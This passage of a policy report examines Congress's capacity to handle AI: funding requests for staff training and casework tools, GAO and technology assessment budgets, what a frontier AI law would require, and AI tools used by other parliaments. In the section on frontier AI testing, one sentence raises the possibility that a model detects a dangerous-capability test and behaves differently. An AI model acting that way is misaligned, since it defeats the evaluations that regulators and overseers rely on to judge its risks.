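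The Foundation made other requests to the same subcommittee. Stewart (2026) asked for $10 million for the House's Modernization Initiatives Account, which pays for technology and other improvements, and $5 million for the security of members and staff. The American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents* shows that a witness from the Bipartisan Policy Center also asked for the $10 million. Anne Meeker, then at the Foundation, requested a casework liaison office.

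### Does using AI help Congress govern it?

Wilson ended her March testimony by arguing that Congress is writing the laws that will govern AI and overseeing the agencies that use it, and cannot do that work "from a position of institutional dependency." Cato Unbound's *Congressional Tech Knowledge Must Start at Home* (2019) made a similar case earlier. In it, a former chief of staff recalled the trepidation of the day in 2001 when the boss traded a pager for a BlackBerry. The essay suggested that the public might never learn how far behind Congress was without hearings that happened to expose a senator's flip phone.

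Using AI probably helps congressional staff with some kinds of oversight. For example, an agency might use a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. An aide who has seen a chatbot cite a bill that doesn't exist is likely to ask how the agency catches wrong answers and whether it retests the system after the vendor changes the model. Without that experience, the aide may ask only what the contract costs. Training could also help staff notice when a company's demonstration avoids the hard cases.

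These gains are plausible, but Wilson gave no example of a hearing or bill that improved because staff had learned to use AI. Experience with one product can also mislead, because someone who uses a restricted chatbot to shorten memos learns little about what the same company's most capable model can do when it runs on its own for a day. Prompting doesn't teach an aide how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, either.

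Congress has wanted that deeper knowledge for some time. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The survey predates ChatGPT by years, so better chatbot training would not have closed the gap those staff described.

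None of the Foundation's technology requests for 2027 would pay for a scientist or engineer to advise a committee on AI policy. The extra reviewers at HIR would have technical skills, but they would assess software for the House's own use.

### Where technical experts could come from

Congress employed such experts in its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from the 1970s until 1995, when it cut off the office's funding. The staff studied scientific and technical questions for committees. Representative Mark Takano of California estimated that restarting the office would cost about $2.5 million and staffing it fully another $35 million, according to Herman on the civic site Countable. Together, that is more than 37 times the cost of the first phase of C-TECH. When Takano made his case, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Ryan, answered that he was already struggling to find money for the bill.

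People close to the Foundation have supported a new technology assessment office. Daniel Schuman, formerly of the Foundation and now at the American Governance Institute, helped write the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, which explains how to build a modern one. The Foundation's own 2027 requests did not include one. A full OTA could examine questions that C-TECH would not, but a careful study can take a year or more, and an AI model can be out of date by then.

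GAO has had a science and technology assessment team since 2019, and it does much of the work that OTA once did. The team's future depends on GAO's overall budget, on which the House and Senate bills differ widely. The House bill would cut GAO's funding by $200 million, about a quarter, to $611.9 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The Senate bill would raise it by nearly 6 percent, according to Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). The difference is roughly $250 million, more than a hundred times everything Wilson requested. GAO would decide how to distribute any cut, but one as large as the House proposes would very likely affect the team.

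The dispute over GAO is mostly about what the agency should be allowed to do, so members will not settle it by learning more about AI. The House bill would also bar GAO from suing over withheld federal spending unless Congress first authorized the suit. An amendment to remove that provision failed 28 to 34, and two attempts to give GAO more money failed 27 to 33 and 27 to 34. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) shows that Democrats cast all the votes in favor and Republicans all the votes against.

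Fellowships bring in technical people faster. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for a year. Sixteen fellows started in January after three weeks of orientation (TechCongress, 2026). A fellow can explain a model evaluation to an aide in the same office on the day the aide needs it for a bill. But 16 people cannot cover 541 offices and the committees, and fellows take much of what they learn about Congress with them when they leave.

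Permanent experts on committee staffs would stay longer and work more closely on the text of the law. But they would work for one party's side of the committee, so the other side might not trust their advice. Hiring an expert for each side would help but cost twice as much. For writing AI law, a few such hires on the relevant committees would probably do more than the same money spent on C-TECH, though C-TECH would do more for the hundreds of aides who never work on an AI bill.

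The Belfer Center (2026), a Harvard research center, proposes another body, a Congressional Futures Office. It argues that Congress has lost some of its "absorptive capacity," meaning its ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. This is the best argument that C-TECH helps lawmaking, because an expert report does little good if nobody in the member's office understands it well enough to act on it. Training can help staff understand such reports, but Congress still needs someone to write them.

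### What a frontier AI bill would require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block training it judged too risky.

C-TECH could help an aide read a company's risk assessment. Someone who has used several models knows that rewording a question can change the answer, and would ask how many wordings the testers tried. The aide might also ask whether they tested the model with the web access and other tools that customers get. Staff with practical experience could also check whether the bill's definition of an "AI agent" accidentally covers the assistant in a word processor.

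Other parts of the law would require the expertise of professional model testers. If a model does not help with a cyberattack during a test, it may be unable to, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. The power to block training is even harder to write into law, because officials would have to judge a model before it exists, based on the plans for building it and the behavior of earlier models. Committees would need advice on what evidence could justify such an order and how much access outside testers must have.

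Many of the people who know these answers work for the companies the law would regulate, including Amodei's. Committees should hear from them, but committees also need advice from someone without a stake in the outcome on whether a proposed test is too weak or a threshold suits one company. GAO is probably the existing support agency best placed to give that advice, if it keeps its funding.

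## Casework, public input and work with other parliaments

Congress can learn how federal programs work from constituents as well as from experts. Every member's office does casework, which means helping constituents who have problems with federal agencies. These cases are sometimes the first sign that a program is failing. Anne Meeker, who led the Foundation's work on the subject, argues that Congress serves constituents well one at a time but learns far too little from their cases.

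### One late benefit

Suppose a widow in Ohio has waited three months for a Social Security survivor's benefit and calls her representative's district office for help. The caseworker first needs her signed consent, because privacy law generally bars an agency from discussing her file without it. Congress passed the CASES Act in 2019 so that people could sign online, but some of the agencies that deal most with the public had still not complied by July 2022, as Matt Lira testified in the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Constituent Services* (2022).

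The caseworker then has to find the right person at the agency. The process varies by agency, according to Meeker's *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework* (2024). Social Security assigns liaisons at its processing centers, most military branches take inquiries through an office in Washington, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau uses a web form with limited tracking. Many offices have sent sensitive cases to liaisons who had left years before. Even the right liaison may have little time. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the Social Security office that helps congressional staff with casework from around 50 employees to as few as three, according to Government Executive's *A developing database of constituent complaints to Congress could help agencies* (2025).

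The liaison looks up the file and finds, say, that a marriage certificate is missing. The caseworker tells the widow what to send and checks back until the payment arrives. The office can press for a quick answer, but it cannot order the agency to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Casework in a Congressional Office* notes that many people expect more, although chamber rules and federal law closely limit what a member may do.

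A chatbot can help a caseworker explain survivor's benefits in plain language, translate the office's blank intake form into Spanish and draft a standard letter with gaps for the name and claim number. The caseworker has to fill in the gaps separately, because House rules keep constituents' information out of chatbots. The rules also make it harder to use software to pick requests for help out of thousands of opinion messages, because the software has to read all of them and would need House approval to handle private data.

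If a chatbot gives a widow the wrong deadline for an appeal, she may lose a benefit the government owes her. If she tells a caseworker on the phone that she is about to lose her apartment, the caseworker can ask the agency to hurry, but an intake form may have no box for that. In FedScoop's *Legislative branch sees boost for modernization in government spending package* (2025), Daniel Schuman accepts some use of AI to draft replies to constituents' questions but considers their very private concerns "a different thing."

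Some cases have no solution inside the agency. Meeker told the Select Committee about a retired math teacher whose Social Security benefits dropped suddenly under the Windfall Elimination Provision, a since-repealed rule that reduced payments to some people with public pensions. Meeker's office could not get the money back, but it worked with local Code for America volunteers to build a calculator so that others could at least anticipate the cut.

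### What pooled cases can show

A single office rarely has enough cases to tell a failing program from a chance rise in complaints. Suppose an office averages two complaints a month about late survivor's benefits. By chance it would get four or more about one month in seven, so four complaints would not alarm anyone. But if a processing center broke down and complaints doubled in all 40 districts it serves, those offices together would get 160 complaints instead of 80, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. Even if only ten of the offices shared their data, a jump from 20 to 40 would be easy to notice. A committee could then ask the agency what had gone wrong at that center.

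The IRS already has a system like this. Its Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who cannot resolve a tax problem through normal channels, received more than 4 million cases between 2001 and 2019 and labeled each with at least one of more than 100 issue codes. Nina Olson, who ran the service in those years, told the Select Committee that her staff used the codes to work out whether a problem was local, regional or national. She reported to Congress twice a year.

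Congressional offices could not do the same because each labeled its cases differently, and they had no way to combine them. At the same hearing as Olson, on 14 July 2022, Meeker proposed a shared set of labels, a requirement that software vendors build it into their products, and an optional feed of anonymized cases to a central database. POPVOX dates the testimony to 2024 on its team page, but the Select Committee had closed by then, and POPVOX, Inc. gives the correct year in its announcement of Meeker's return. The error may come from her April 2024 testimony to House appropriators.

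The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress adopted the idea on 29 September 2022. Its *Recommendations to Improve Constituent Engagement and Constituent Services* (2022) called for standard categories, developed with caseworkers, and a dashboard for offices that chose to take part.

The House Digital Service, a technology team under the CAO, began building that system, CaseCompass, in 2024. A working group of caseworkers helped the team draw up a single list of agency programs, issues and types of inquiry. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) described a prototype that could filter cases by agency and issue and show how long each agency took to resolve them. The developers also checked the labeling with sample text written by AI. This avoids exposing anyone's case, but real letters are messier and may describe several problems before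 getting to the main one.

Removing names does not always make a case anonymous, because a rural district may have only one family waiting for a rare benefit. Lira suggested leaving the records in each office and querying them there, so the central system would not need to hold the files. That system would still have to hide very small totals.

The totals also depend on which offices choose to share their data, and they leave out people who don't know that a member of Congress can help. An office that advertises its casework will probably get more requests. A committee can therefore use CaseCompass to find problems to investigate, but it would need the agency's own records to find out how many people a failure had affected.

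The House unveiled its framework for combining the data on 9 September 2025. Government Executive asked the CAO's office when CaseCompass would be fully working and did not get an immediate answer. It is still unclear how many offices have joined.

### Help for caseworkers

Meeker created the Foundation's Casework Navigator program, which has its own newsletter. The program aims to strengthen casework and use what caseworkers learn to inform policy. But caseworkers also need things only the House or the agencies can provide. In *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework* (March 2026), Meeker made three requests of House appropriators.

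The first was a Casework Liaison Office under the CAO, which would cost $350,000 to $450,000 in its first year. It would start with one full-time employee, who would maintain CaseCompass, pass information between agencies and caseworkers, organize the advice that caseworkers now trade on Microsoft Teams, and represent caseworkers when the CAO deals with software vendors. House offices lose their agency contacts when experienced caseworkers leave, and a permanent office could preserve some of those contacts. The price looks high for one employee, at more than twice what C-TECH would cost per employee. Meeker based the figure on comparable functions such as the House Intern Resource Office, but did not break it down.

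Meeker also asked for a fuller directory of agency contacts. The CRS list covers liaisons in Washington but omits the regional offices and processing centers that caseworkers often need. CRS objected that such a list would take too many resources. Meeker replied that caseworkers in 441 offices were already doing the work separately. If each office spent just 20 hours a year on its list, that would add up to 8,820 hours, or more than four full-time jobs. Not all of that work is duplicated, because an office in Maine does not need contacts in Arizona, while CRS would have to track both. CRS could reduce its share of the work by letting caseworkers correct the entries they use, and Meeker wanted the liaison office to pass on such updates.

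Meeker's last request was a ban on using federal funds to restrict agencies' replies to casework inquiries. During presidential transitions and reorganizations, caseworkers' emails have bounced and their calls have gone unanswered. The ban might stop an agency from ordering its staff not to reply, but it would not help three liaisons do the work of 50. Meeker also wanted agencies to report how many inquiries they receive, how long they take to answer and how many liaisons they employ. Those numbers might help more than the ban, because appropriators could see which agencies had too few people.

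Congress had already taken some of the preliminary steps. The funding law of November 2025 put $4 million into the House's Modernization Initiatives Account, which pays for CaseCompass among other projects. The accompanying House report recognized CaseCompass and raised the possibility of adding local and regional contacts to the CRS directory. The Senate report encouraged the Senate sergeant at arms to find ways to track casework data. FedScoop quoted Aubrey Wilson calling the directory language "a huge win," but by March Meeker was asking for the directory again.

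The 2027 requests have fewer known results so far. Like C-TECH, they are missing from the Congressional Research Service's list of committee amendments, though the committee's report may address them. Congress does not appear to have funded the liaison office or enacted the ban.

### Advice from departing officials

Casework may show that a benefit is late, but the people who ran the program are more likely to know why. They usually lack permission to take such problems to Congress, and agencies' legislative affairs offices tend to relay political and top-level concerns instead. When large numbers of federal employees left in 2025, many became free to talk. On 2 September, the Foundation and four partners launched Departure Dialogues to collect their advice (Bravender, 2025, *Platform invites departing feds to send Congress advice*).

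Participants recorded a video or wrote down their views on TheirStory, an oral history platform. Talk to the City, an open-source AI tool, then grouped related ideas into clusters. The Foundation published the results as three interactive reports on federal modernization, health and environment agencies, and international programs. Readers can open a cluster to see the quotations behind it, and compare responses by agency and length of service. The quotations make it fairly easy to catch a comment in the wrong group, but a point that the software left out is harder to notice.

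Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) reported that the project had 50 participants. At that size, it did not really need AI, because an aide could read all 50 submissions. POPVOX Foundation calls the project a "working proof of concept" for committees, which might one day ask thousands of people about a program.

Participants often complained that Congress adds requirements and rarely removes them. Vikki Stein, who spent 30 years at the US Agency for International Development, described reporting rules that were each reasonable but together took staff away from checking whether programs worked. Participants also criticized the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress wrote it to spare the public from filling in forms, but critics say it also makes it harder for agencies to ask people whether a service is any good.

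Rob Shriver of Democracy Forward, one of the partner groups, said at the launch that about 200,000 civil servants would leave at the end of that September alone. Fifty participants equal one in 4,000 of that number. The participants also volunteered after losing their jobs in a bitter political fight, and the project includes no employees who stayed. It therefore cannot show how common a problem is, and even a theme in half the submissions might be rare across the government.

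Advice from volunteers can still reveal problems worth checking. If a former official says that a clause stops a program from working, a committee can read the clause, ask the agency for its side and survey a random sample of current staff if it needs to know how widespread the problem is. The project's reports suggest that committees should collect such advice whenever they renew a program, or invite mid-level experts to structured listening sessions.

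### Lessons from other parliaments

The Foundation has trained and briefed legislators and their staff in other countries on AI since 2023. It has also published online guides for members of parliament on tasks such as summarizing phone notes, preparing hearing memos and translating documents. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Resources for MPs and Parliament Staff* (2026) reproduces the Foundation's reasons for publishing the guides. In a 2024 survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global association of parliaments, 82 percent of parliaments said learning from other parliaments was a key to innovation.

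The Foundation's sister company, POPVOX, Inc., describes its ParlLink system as part of the legislative data infrastructure behind POPVOX.com. The company also runs the work with US state and local governments and rehired Meeker to lead it.

Wilson presented several foreign examples to the House modernization subcommittee in December 2025. Tools that search public records are the easiest of these to copy. In late 2023, Estonia's parliament began piloting two AI assistants for members and staff, built on OpenAI's technology. They search the parliament's legislative databases and the official gazette, and can answer questions in Estonian or English, such as where a bill stands. The European Parliament's Archibot uses Anthropic's Claude to search more than two million documents and is open to the public.

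According to Wilson, Anthropic reports that Archibot cut the time users spend finding and analyzing documents by 80 percent. Anthropic sells the model behind Archibot, and Wilson did not explain how the company measured the saving. A fair test would also count the relevant documents that each method missed. Still, a similar tool would suit Congress well. Bills are already public on Congress.gov, so one institution could build it for all 541 offices without using anyone's private data.

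Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses Ulysses 6, one of eight tools in its Ulysses AI suite, to process comments that citizens leave on draft laws through an online portal. Some bills draw tens of thousands of comments. The software groups those that make similar arguments, estimates whether they are positive or negative, and presents the main points for and against. Grouping can hide a rare but important comment, such as a pharmacist's warning that a bill misnames a drug, so staff should also look through the comments that fit no group.

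Brazil's system works on comments that arrive in one place. In the House, most comments go to individual members, who keep their own mail and may not want to share it. A committee would be a better place to try something like Ulysses 6, since the committee could collect comments on a bill through a single page. The Select Committee found in 2022 that House committees had no standard way to do this.

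Wilson's most ambitious example of public input was four online dialogues among Israelis and Palestinians in 2024, run with Remesh, an AI-assisted platform. Wilson testified that they "contributed to the ultimate contours of a final agreement," but did not identify any term that changed because of them. The dialogues are better evidence that people in a bitter conflict will take part than that negotiators will act on the results.

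Estonia's other project, Bürokratt, would be much harder for Congress to copy. It gives citizens a single chat window for 18 government agencies, where they can renew an identity card, apply for a permit or report a car accident. Other governments can use the code for free, but Congress does not run the passport office or Social Security. It could fund or order a shared service, but the agencies would have to build it. If that service worked, fewer people would need a caseworker.

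Wilson imagined a simpler tool, a chatbot on a member's website that tells a constituent who has lost a passport which forms to fill in and which caseworker to call. The subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, asked how such a chatbot could give accurate answers, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from subcommittee hearing on future of constituent engagement* (2025). The House could write and check the answers to common questions once, then let each office add its own caseworkers' names and phone numbers. Members would keep control of their websites, and when the State Department changed a form, one person could correct the answer for every office.
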